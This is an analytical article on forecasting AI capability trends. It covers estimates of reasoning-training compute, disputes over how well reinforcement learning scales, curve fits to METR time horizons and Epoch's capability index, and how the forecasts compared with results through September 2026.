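Forecasting when the slowdown would come required knowing how much compute reasoning training already used, and companies disclosed very little. In May 2025 Epoch AI pieced together what was public. At o3's release OpenAI had shown a chart of AIME accuracy against compute, on which o3 used 10 times as much compute as o1. Epoch took the axis to mean reasoning training alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart used 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scored about 25%, which would be hard to believe if the axis covered all of its training.

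A ratio doesn't give an absolute amount of compute, so Epoch used DeepSeek's R1, which scored similarly to o1, as a stand-in. It estimated that R1's reasoning training used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2 trillion tokens of attempts, and cost about $1 million. That compute is around 20% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

The 20% now looks too high. DeepSeek later published the number of rounds and the length limit for R1-Zero. Even if all 5.3 million attempts had run to the limit, the model would have written about 210 billion tokens, a tenth of Epoch's figure. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts R1-Zero's reasoning training at 100,000 processor-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining. The share of FLOP is probably lower still, because processors work less efficiently in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a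 minority of R&D compute spending* assumes they run at 5% to 20% of peak speed, against 15% to 35% in pretraining. These figures leave out R1's own reinforcement learning stages, but those would have to be several times longer than R1-Zero's to bring the share back to 20%.

According to Epoch, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10²³ FLOP for reasoning training, under 1% of the pretraining compute of the Llama model it came from, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01% of its base model's. Both had impressive scores, but both had first trained on chains of thought written by other reasoning models (R1 and o3-mini). Like s1, they show that a developer can copy the skill with little compute, but they are weak evidence of how much o1 and o3 needed.

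The remaining clue came from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on reasoning training. He said that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions. He called this a unique "crossover point", at which a powerful new method is early on its scaling curve. Epoch could not tell whether his dollar amounts described real models, but they imply that no company had come near 10²⁶ FLOP, which is roughly what hundreds of millions of dollars would buy.

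### When the two stages would meet

Epoch's projection needs only three numbers: the size of reasoning training, the size of the largest training runs, and the time reasoning training takes to grow tenfold. If R1 was near the frontier of reasoning training in January 2025, and the largest runs used about 10²⁶ FLOP in total, the gap was

$$\log_{10}\frac{10^{26}}{6\times10^{23}} \approx 2.2 \text{ tenfold increases.}$$

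At one tenfold increase every three to five months, reasoning training would catch up in 7 to 11 months, between August and December 2025. Epoch's forecast was "perhaps within a year". If R1's reasoning training was ten times smaller than estimated, as DeepSeek's later figures suggest, the gap was 3.2 tenfold increases and reasoning training would catch up between November 2025 and May 2026. At that growth rate, a tenfold error in the starting point shifts the date by only three to five months.

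After that, reasoning training could grow only as fast as total training compute. Its growth would drop from tenfold every three to five months, which is 250-fold to 10,000-fold a year, to about fourfold a year. Charts from OpenAI and DeepSeek suggested that scores rise by a roughly fixed amount with each tenfold increase in reasoning training. If so, the yearly gain in scores from scaling it up would fall to between a quarter and a seventh of what it had been.

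Epoch said only that progress might slow once compute growth did. Developers could run out of good problems to train on before then. But if most of the progress had come from better data and algorithms, it could continue after compute growth slowed. Epoch thought o3 was very likely still below the ceiling.

### Ord's case that reasoning training scales poorly

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, was more pessimistic. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), he argued that reasoning training gives a poor return even while companies can still afford to scale it up.

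Ord began with the gains from the first reasoning models. Ho and Berg had split Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain about evenly between training and inference. Ord used the same data but compared the model with its predecessor at equal numbers of tokens, and found it only somewhat better. Most of the improvement came from making good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. The analyses differ mainly over the version with thinking switched off, which already wrote longer answers than its predecessor. Ho and Berg attribute its whole gain to training, while Ord counts the extra length as inference. Ord's split is more useful for estimating cost, since a company pays for training once and for inference with every answer. But it understates the value of reasoning training, because a model without that training gains little from extra tokens, as DeepSeek found with GPT-4o.

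Ord then compared the two charts from OpenAI's o1 announcement. Labels on a later version show that each chart covers a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, o1's AIME score rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with more reasoning training. In log-odds, the gains are 2.8 and 1.4, so reasoning training needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same improvement. Matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute would take a 10,000-fold increase in reasoning training compute.

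OpenAI's o3 chart gives a similar slope. Accuracy on a different AIME set rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in reasoning training, or 0.76 in log-odds per tenfold increase. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 gave 1.73 for pretraining, if GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute. A tenfold increase in reasoning training therefore raised the log-odds by less than half as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining, but in 2024 it cost far less.

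Ord estimated that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take 1,000,000 times as much reasoning training. He assumed that such a jump takes 100 times the pretraining compute, that 1,000 times the inference compute has the same effect, and that reasoning training needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference. He took the 1,000 from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, but it is the most pessimistic reading of their results. At Jones's exchange rate, 15 times the inference compute replaces 10 times the pretraining compute, so the jump would take about 225 times the inference compute, or about 50,000 times the reasoning training. Villalobos and Atkinson's range for step-by-step reasoning starts at 100 times, which gives 10,000, so the answer could be anywhere between 10,000 and 1,000,000.

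Any of those multiples is out of reach once reasoning training is as large as pretraining, as the total cost of a run shows:

| Reasoning training relative to pretraining | Total compute (pretraining = 1) | Cost of the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | total rises 1.09 times |
| equal | 2 | total rises 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 11 | total rises 5.5 times |
| 100 times | 101 | total rises 9.2 times |

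Ord estimated in November 2025 that companies had already increased reasoning training about a millionfold while no more than doubling their total training compute. Another millionfold increase would need a million times that total. For xAI's Grok 4, which trained on 200,000 processors, he calculated that this would take five new data centres for every processor and five years of the world's electricity. He thought a further 10-fold or 100-fold increase in reasoning training might bring "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5. After that, he expected companies to rely mainly on inference compute, which adds to the cost of every answer.

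### Replies on cost and on slopes

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), Epoch AI agreed with Ord that extra inference is often a more efficient way to raise a score than extra reasoning training, but doubted that the high cost of inference would last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at its low setting needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year. Epoch's rough estimate for the general trend is that costs fall 5 to 10 times a year. At the top of that range, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $500 two years later.

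Falling prices weaken Ord's point about lasting costs more than his point about the frontier, because a company that wants the best possible score today still pays today's price. Epoch admits that prices may appear to fall faster than they do, because small models trained on a larger model's answers do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be brittle elsewhere.

Epoch also objected that Ord had estimated his slopes from a handful of points on charts that leave out the actual amounts of compute. The labelled version shows the relative scale, but it still has very few points, all from one company and one exam. Better algorithms can also make the slope steeper. Epoch noted that the best recipe tested by Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, though on much smaller models than o1 and o3.

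In a separate dispute over METR's time horizons, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* criticised METR's chart for leaving out what the work costs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then compared each model's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. For tasks of the length that each leading model completes half the time, this ratio had not risen from one model to the next. Longer tasks cost more, but they also cost more when people do them. When Redwood capped spending at one thirty-second of the human cost, time horizons still doubled about every three months. For software tasks at least, this is good evidence that models have improved in ways that paying for more thinking cannot explain.

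### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Ord and Epoch were arguing over slopes because nobody outside the companies had measured them carefully. Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta or at universities, made the first large attempt in October 2025, using more than 400,000 processor-hours. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training. An S-curve fitted the pass rate better than the power law used for pretraining:

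$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^{B}}$$

R is the pass rate after C processor-hours, R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Take an invented run that starts at 10% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 4,000 hours and B equal to 1:

| Processor-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last fourfold increase |
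|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | |
| 4,000 | 35% | 15 points |
| 16,000 | 50% | 15 points |
| 64,000 | 57% | 7 points |
| 256,000 | 59% | 2 points |

Someone who saw only the first three rows would call the curve log-linear and forecast 65% for the next. OpenAI's o1 charts probably show the middle of an S-curve, and data from that part give very little indication of where the ceiling is.

Khatri and colleagues could find the ceiling on a model's pass rate by training for long enough. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours of their largest run and extended it to 100,000, and the actual pass rate stayed close to the extended curve. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, a fit to 16,000 hours stayed accurate to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run located the ceiling to within about 2 percentage points. Ceilings differed between training recipes, and some recipes that did better early on did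 worse later. At one stage of the work, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The larger model also exceeded the smaller one's best score with a sixth of the reasoning training.

Interconnects called this a "bombshell paper" in *How to scale RL* and described the leading companies' interest in predicting such learning curves as a poorly kept secret. The method is very useful to a developer deciding whether to continue a run, but much less useful for forecasting AI progress. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from runs with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, whereas these extrapolations cover a factor of two or three. They also hold the model and the training problems fixed, and each new generation of models changes both.

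*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) connects the curve to the older scaling laws. Among models given the same amount of reasoning training, those with a lower pretraining loss scored higher, and this relation became more regular with more reasoning training. Pretraining loss predicted scores after reasoning training better than scores before it. This measure, which forecasters used before o1, is therefore still useful for forecasting, and a larger pretraining run should make later reasoning training more productive.

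Whether a general law exists is less clear. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested scaling laws on programs trained to play a game called Craftax. Laws fitted to small runs accurately predicted results at 10 to 100 times the compute, but no single log-linear law held throughout training. The researchers argue that such laws need not exist for every task, since in reinforcement learning a system produces its own training data, which change as it improves. Their evidence comes from one game and involves no language models, so it is a reason for caution but does not contradict the results of Khatri and colleagues.

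### Two S-curves in place of an exponential

Forecasters could also look for a slowdown in the scores themselves. METR had concluded that its time horizon grows exponentially. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 note by Ge, Bastani and Bastani, instead fitted a single S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

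They also proposed a model with one part for base capability and another for reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, and b and r are S-curves for base and reasoning capability. The reasoning term applies only to reasoning models. In this fit, base capability reached its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning capability should reach its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

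Their explanation is that several technologies, each following its own S-curve, can together look like steady exponential growth as long as a new one takes off when an old one levels off. On this view, growth stops unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. This is plausible, but the mathematical version they prove fits the history badly. It multiplies the S-curves together, and the growth rate of such a product can only fall over time, but time horizons grew faster after reasoning models arrived. The fitted formula can reproduce that speedup because of its extra "1 +", so the proof supports the explanation less than it seems to.

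The fit is also weak evidence. It has six adjustable numbers for 15 models, only seven of which reason. Ge and colleagues compare models by their average squared error, which is 204 for the two S-curves and 340 for METR's exponential. When they replace both S-curves with exponentials, the error is 2,875. That version reduces to METR's curve if the reasoning term is close to zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well. Its error is eight times larger only because they fitted it to task results and METR's curve to the horizons. Ge and colleagues warn that the errors aren't comparable, and say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. A later conference version has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

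Measured time horizons soon exceeded the single S-curve's probable ceiling. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection. o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes seven weeks before the fitted inflection date, so the ceiling was probably around four hours. By the time of *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the longest measured horizon was 12 hours. Measurements that long are noisy, but this one would have to be about three times too high to fit the curve.

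The two-part forecast is harder to score because the version of METR's chart that Nguyen and Fithian examined ends in May 2026, before the forecast departs from the exponential. Newsroom America reports that gains have continued on the verifiable tasks in METR's updated chart, which includes longer tasks. That counts against an early plateau but doesn't rule out slower growth.

### What happened by September 2026

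The ECI gives a better test, because it covers many benchmarks and does not have METR's upper limit. Epoch's fit to the records since o1 is a straight line of 14 points a year, with no visible bend. The individual records were less regular:

| Period | Record at the start | Record at the end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to April 2025 | 136.6 (o1-mini) | 147.1 (o3) | 18 |
| April to October 2025 | 147.1 (o3) | 150.3 (GPT-5 Pro) | 7 |
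| October 2025 to April 2026 | 150.3 (GPT-5 Pro) | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 21 |
| April to September 2026 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | 12 |

The whole series shows no lasting slowdown, although one seemed to have arrived in October 2025, about when Epoch had projected. GPT-5 Pro was then near the bottom of the range around Epoch's line for that date, and the record had been rising at close to the old rate of 6 points a year. Over the next six months it rose three times as fast. The slow and fast periods are both short and were chosen with hindsight, so neither means much by itself.

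Epoch AI's May 2025 projection did not include a score that could be compared with later results. If the record had followed the line of 14 points a year until January 2026 and then slowed fully to the old rate of 6 points a year, it would have been about 160 in early September. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, within the 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8 that Epoch AI gives for that date if the trend continues. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with a return to the old rate, but they could still fit a mild slowdown.

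The same line gives 168.8 for 3 December 2026, with a range of 165.2 to 175.0. If the record were still 166 on 1 January 2027, it would fall just below the range for that date, which starts at 166.2.

### Compute, data or algorithms

The forecast was that reasoning training would catch up with pretraining and that progress would then slow. There is some evidence for the first part. According to Ord, a chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4's reasoning training was already about as large as its pretraining. In November, he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point but had not reached it. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) says that Cursor, a maker of coding software, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had been used to pretrain the base model. This is weak support, because Digital Applied is a marketing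 firm reporting a company's claim second-hand.

Reasoning training could still grow after it caught up with pretraining, though. Epoch found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A company can enlarge its final run for a while by using less compute for experiments. Pretraining could grow again too. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of gains came from later training alone. It also reports that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems. If SemiAnalysis is right, some of the gains in 2026 probably came from larger base models. Ord assumed that pretraining had stalled for good when concluding that only inference was left to scale.

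Developers also found more to train on, though Epoch had worried in 2025 that suitable problems would run short. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reported that by February 2026 Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, was working mostly on reinforcement learning. Epoch added in its February reply to Ord that much of the effort since o3 had gone into new subjects beyond mathematics and coding. An index that averages many benchmarks would keep rising as reasoning training reached more of them, even if the return in each subject was falling.

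Small models offer a rough check on how much progress depended on model size. Google's Flash models have to stay cheap to run, which limits their size. Their ECI score rose from 140.8 in April 2025 to 157.1 in August 2026, about 12 points a year, nearly as fast as the record score. Better data, better algorithms and training on larger models' answers probably explain most of that gain. Longer chains of thought may explain some of it too. Google does not publish how much compute it uses for either stage of training.

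## 2025 to 2026: how forecasters changed their methods

Like Google, most leading developers were keeping their training compute figures private by early 2025, so forecasters lacked the data to extend the old curves. The figures would not have helped much anyway, because a forecast based on training compute would have wrongly ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. Many forecasters switched to using model release dates, which are public.

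### From compute to release date

In February 2025, five months after o1, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues) compared compute with release date as inputs for forecasting. It tested six methods, combining each input with three ways of predicting a test score. Its compute measure was Owen's scaled compute, which counts only pretraining.

The simplest route fits an S-curve directly from the input to the score. The other routes first estimate general ability, using either PC-1 or a model's rating on Chatbot Arena. PC-1 is the first and most informative of Ruan and colleagues' weighted averages of test scores. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. On these routes, ability rises in a straight line with the input and the score follows an S-curve in ability, much as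 in Ruan's two linked equations. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to models that held the record when they came out, because they wanted to forecast the best model at a given time, not the average one.

For the back-test they took 38 models with known scores on six tests and sorted them by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then refitted with two groups to predict the third, and finally used three groups to predict the newest. The table gives the typical error for record-setting models, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points:

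| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date gave the best predictions overall, but only when it was used to predict a measure of ability, which was then used to predict scores. Compute was slightly better at predicting scores directly. The comparison also rests on very few models, and some of the test periods lasted only two months, so a gap between 0.082 and 0.105 is weak evidence that dates are the better input. Release date was a poor predictor for models that did not set records. When Pimpale and colleagues tried to predict the scores of all 38 models, the error was 0.146 using release date and 0.102 using compute. This is to be expected, since companies release both small and large models in any given month.

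Release date is a convenient predictor of a model's performance because it stands in for everything that tends to improve over time, including compute, data and algorithms. A trend fitted to release dates would also reflect the effect of reasoning training once the data included enough reasoning models. But a forecaster can't use such a trend to tell that the pace is about to change, or to explain why it did.

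### How the forecast turned out

Pimpale and colleagues based their real forecast on Chatbot Arena ratings, because nearly every leading model had one. They chose three tests of agents: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (tasks from professional hacking competitions) and RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that a human expert gets 1).

They made separate forecasts for models run with a simple scaffold and with the best public one, because the scaffold greatly affects scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their own simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best one on the public leaderboard. For January 2026, they forecast 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with a strong one.

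The forecasters warned that they had fitted almost all of their forecast to models from the pretraining era. Their method had no term for the inference compute that reasoning models use, so they thought the forecast might be too conservative.

On SWE-bench Verified it was too optimistic. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, about 6 points below the forecast. In Epoch AI's own runs, 87% of the problems had been within reach of at least one model, so to meet the forecast a single model would have had to solve nearly everything that any model ever had. The warning was right about the other two tests. Cybench reached 82% against a forecast of 66%, and RE-Bench reached 1.13 against 0.73. Pimpale and colleagues had not expected RE-Bench to reach 1 until around December 2026, though their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033 and could hardly have missed. (The 1.13 covers only five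 of the seven RE-Bench problems.)

The forecast missed by 6 points in one direction and 16 in the other, so a single correction for reasoning models probably would not have fixed it. At the time, SWE-bench Verified scores were already well up their S-curve, while Cybench scores still had most of their range left.

### METR's doubling time

METR had plotted its time horizons against release date from the start, so it had no input to replace. What changed was the set of models that people used for the trend. The original study, in March 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite and recalculated the trend over three periods:

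| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Growth per year at the enlarged-suite rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 17 times |

METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the enlarged-suite figure for the whole period borrows their old results.

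Part of the speedup comes from the new tasks. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, which makes the trend line steeper even though the models are the same. But the doubling time also fell from 196 to 109 days on the original suite when METR used only recent models, so the new tasks can't explain most of the change.

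The choice of baseline makes a large difference even within a year. In mid-January 2026 the longest horizon was about 5.3 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. By the end of December it would reach about 18 hours on the oldest baseline, 34 hours on the trend since 2023, and 82 hours on the trend since 2024.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, started her forecast that month from the long-run trend, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She put a 20% chance each on less than 15 hours and more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by 5 March she considered her forecast much too low. She didn't take the estimate literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but a model needed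 only one more doubling in ten months to reach her median.

### Why the newest horizons are unreliable

That interval is wide because the suite has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of them and used estimates for the rest. It issued its warning about horizons above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart.

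In a note from March, METR (2026) examined how much its estimates depend on the analysis. Its formula for the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where σ turns log-odds into a probability, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR had been using a penalty that made these curves too flat, and removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Other choices were defensible but also changed the result for Opus 4.6:

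| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 7 hours |
| Treating no task as longer than 8 hours | about 10 to 11 hours |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | perhaps 8 hours, but anywhere from 5 to 12 |

In the second row, counting Opus 4.6's occasional failures on very easy tasks as successes shortens its horizon by three hours, even though its results are better. Those failures flatten the curve, and a flatter curve falls more slowly on long tasks, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

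The drop to seven hours comes mainly from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are public. Opus 4.6 did very well on them, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public task from the suite. METR thinks the result is probably real and that it shows how much a few tasks can change an estimate. The last row reflects errors in the human times. METR usually estimates these times to within a factor of four, and the longest listed times are the most likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

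The doubling time is much more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertain human completion times, failed human attempts and tasks that no person finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort long tasks more than short ones and could change the slope.

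Horizons can rise with little extra ability between 2 and 30 minutes, and this does affect the slope. Leading models passed through this stretch after GPT-4 (about 3.5 minutes in 2023) and before Claude 3.7 Sonnet (about 60 minutes in February 2025). Nguyen and Fithian, who identified the stretch, do not dispute that the measured horizons grew exponentially.

METR's newest results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Press coverage of the update reported that horizons were doubling every four months. That was the usual figure by then, although the estimate in METR's original paper was seven months.

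### Eight curves and four measures

A forecaster can always make a trend look faster by starting it later, so the speedup needed a fairer test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, asked which kind of curve best predicts scores it has not yet seen. It used four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
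- an index of mathematics tests, including MATH's hardest level, FrontierMath and practice AIME problems;
- an index of results on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch built the mathematics and WeirdML indices with the same kind of method as the ECI. In this method, a model of ability θ has probability σ(a(θ − b)) of answering a question correctly, where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

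It then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, t is time in years since the earliest model, and the other letters are constants that the fit chooses:

| Curve | Formula | What it says about progress |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | constant pace |
| Two separate lines | one line for reasoning models, one for the rest | a jump and a new pace |
| Bent line | a straight line, with a bend if the data support one | a new pace without a jump |
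| Line with a logarithm | a + t(b + c ln t) | pace rises, more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | pace rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | pace rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | pace grows by a fixed percentage a year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | score becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Curves with more constants nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch judged them on prediction. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and predicted those of the following six months. It then added the next model, refitted and predicted again. The measure of error was the root mean square, which counts large misses more heavily:

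$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}$$

Here y is a model's actual score, ŷ is its predicted score and n is the number of predictions. If a curve predicts 133 and 134 for two models that score 136 and 142, the errors are 3 and 8 and the RMSE is 6.0.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, two separate lines gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had jumped above the older line, and their scores then rose roughly two to three times as fast. Epoch later found a similar difference on the ECI, 14 points a year against 6. Two lines still predicted best under four ways of choosing the data, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases. Epoch also dropped one model at a time to see whether another curve would predict better. On any single measure, several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could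 not give a precise growth rate.

The two-line curve could not have predicted o1, because forecasters needed data from reasoning models to fit the second line. It is useful now because nearly all leading models are reasoning models, so forecasting with it amounts to extending a straight line through the records since September 2024 and ignoring older ones. METR's trend since 2024 works in much the same way.

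The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line predicted scores best, with no sign of a speedup. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like this. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of pace.

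Epoch also points out that the three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics. The measures overlap, and answers in both fields are easy to check, so speedups on three of the four are weaker evidence of a general speedup than they seem. Results on the judgment-heavy tasks in METR's November update also weaken the case for one. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

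### When did progress speed up?

If reasoning models caused the speedup, progress should have accelerated in September 2024, when o1 appeared. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, found that the record ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, five months too early. It also found a 40% speedup in METR's time horizons in October 2024, a month after o1.

One possible explanation for the April date is that models really did improve before o1. In Epoch's data, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and by 9 April 2024 the record had risen only to 127.3. Within the next seven weeks, GPT-4o reached 128.3 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 132.3, and neither was a reasoning model. The evidence is thin, though. The range around Gemini's score runs from 125.2 to 134.0, so there may have been no jump at all.

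The other possibility is that the method puts the date too early. A bent line has to be continuous, so it can't show a sudden jump. Suppose that the whole change came with o1. On its release date, Epoch's line for models without reasoning training stood at about 133 and its line for the records since then at about 138. The newer line is steeper by 8 points a year, so going back in time the gap of 5 points closes in

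$$\frac{5}{14 - 6} \approx 0.6 \text{ years,}$$

which means that the two lines meet in about February 2024. A bent line would therefore turn months before any reasoning model existed, and April is well within the error of this estimate, since each point of gap moves the meeting date by about six weeks. The early date is no evidence against reasoning models as the cause.

METR's October date is easier to square with o1, but it is doubtful too, because leading models were then passing through the 2-to-30-minute stretch.

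### The explanations and what they predict

Epoch favors the arrival of reasoning models as the explanation, but says it can't separate the effects of reasoning training, extra inference compute and long chains of thought, because all three spread within a few months. If this explanation is right, gains should be largest where a program can check the answers, and progress should slow once developers can no longer expand reasoning training faster than the rest of the run. The pattern across subjects fits the first prediction well. The slowdown had not appeared in the ECI by September 2026.

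Developers may also have used reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before o1, in models that did not write long chains of thought. Epoch mentions the growing interest in reinforcement learning as a possible cause alongside reasoning models. If so, some ordinary models from 2024 should have been nearly as good as the first reasoning models. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, scoring 134.1 on the ECI, about a point below o1-preview. Companies disclose too little about training for outsiders to tell whether reinforcement learning was the reason.

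The comparison period may have been unusually slow, in which case the speedup would shrink when measured against a longer history. The ECI rose by 7.2 points in the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by only 1.5 in the 13 months after that. The later rate of 14 points a year is still about double the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 rate, so a slow 2023 explains only part of the change.

The most consequential explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. If so, progress should keep accelerating, with no single date for the change. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) claims to have found such an effect there. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving at about twice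 the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic had not released. In the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

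Public data so far show a much smaller speedup. The best ECI score from any company rose by about 15 points a year between March 2024 and October 2025, and by about 17 points a year from then until September 2026. OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These figures cover the whole industry or OpenAI alone, so they don't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic. But a doubling would show clearly in them if it had happened across the industry and reached released models.

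### Re-anchoring after o3

A survey that was open when OpenAI announced o3 shows how people who forecast by judgment, rather than by fitting curves, adjusted to the new models. AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the best AI benchmark scores at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every human task by 2030, so the group was unusually confident of fast progress. Some weeks after the survey opened, the organisers replaced the reference scores with ones that included o3.

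| Test | Reference score | Reference after o3 | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | unchanged | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | unchanged | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

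The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30% below the result among people who answered before o3 and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the combined median fell between the two.

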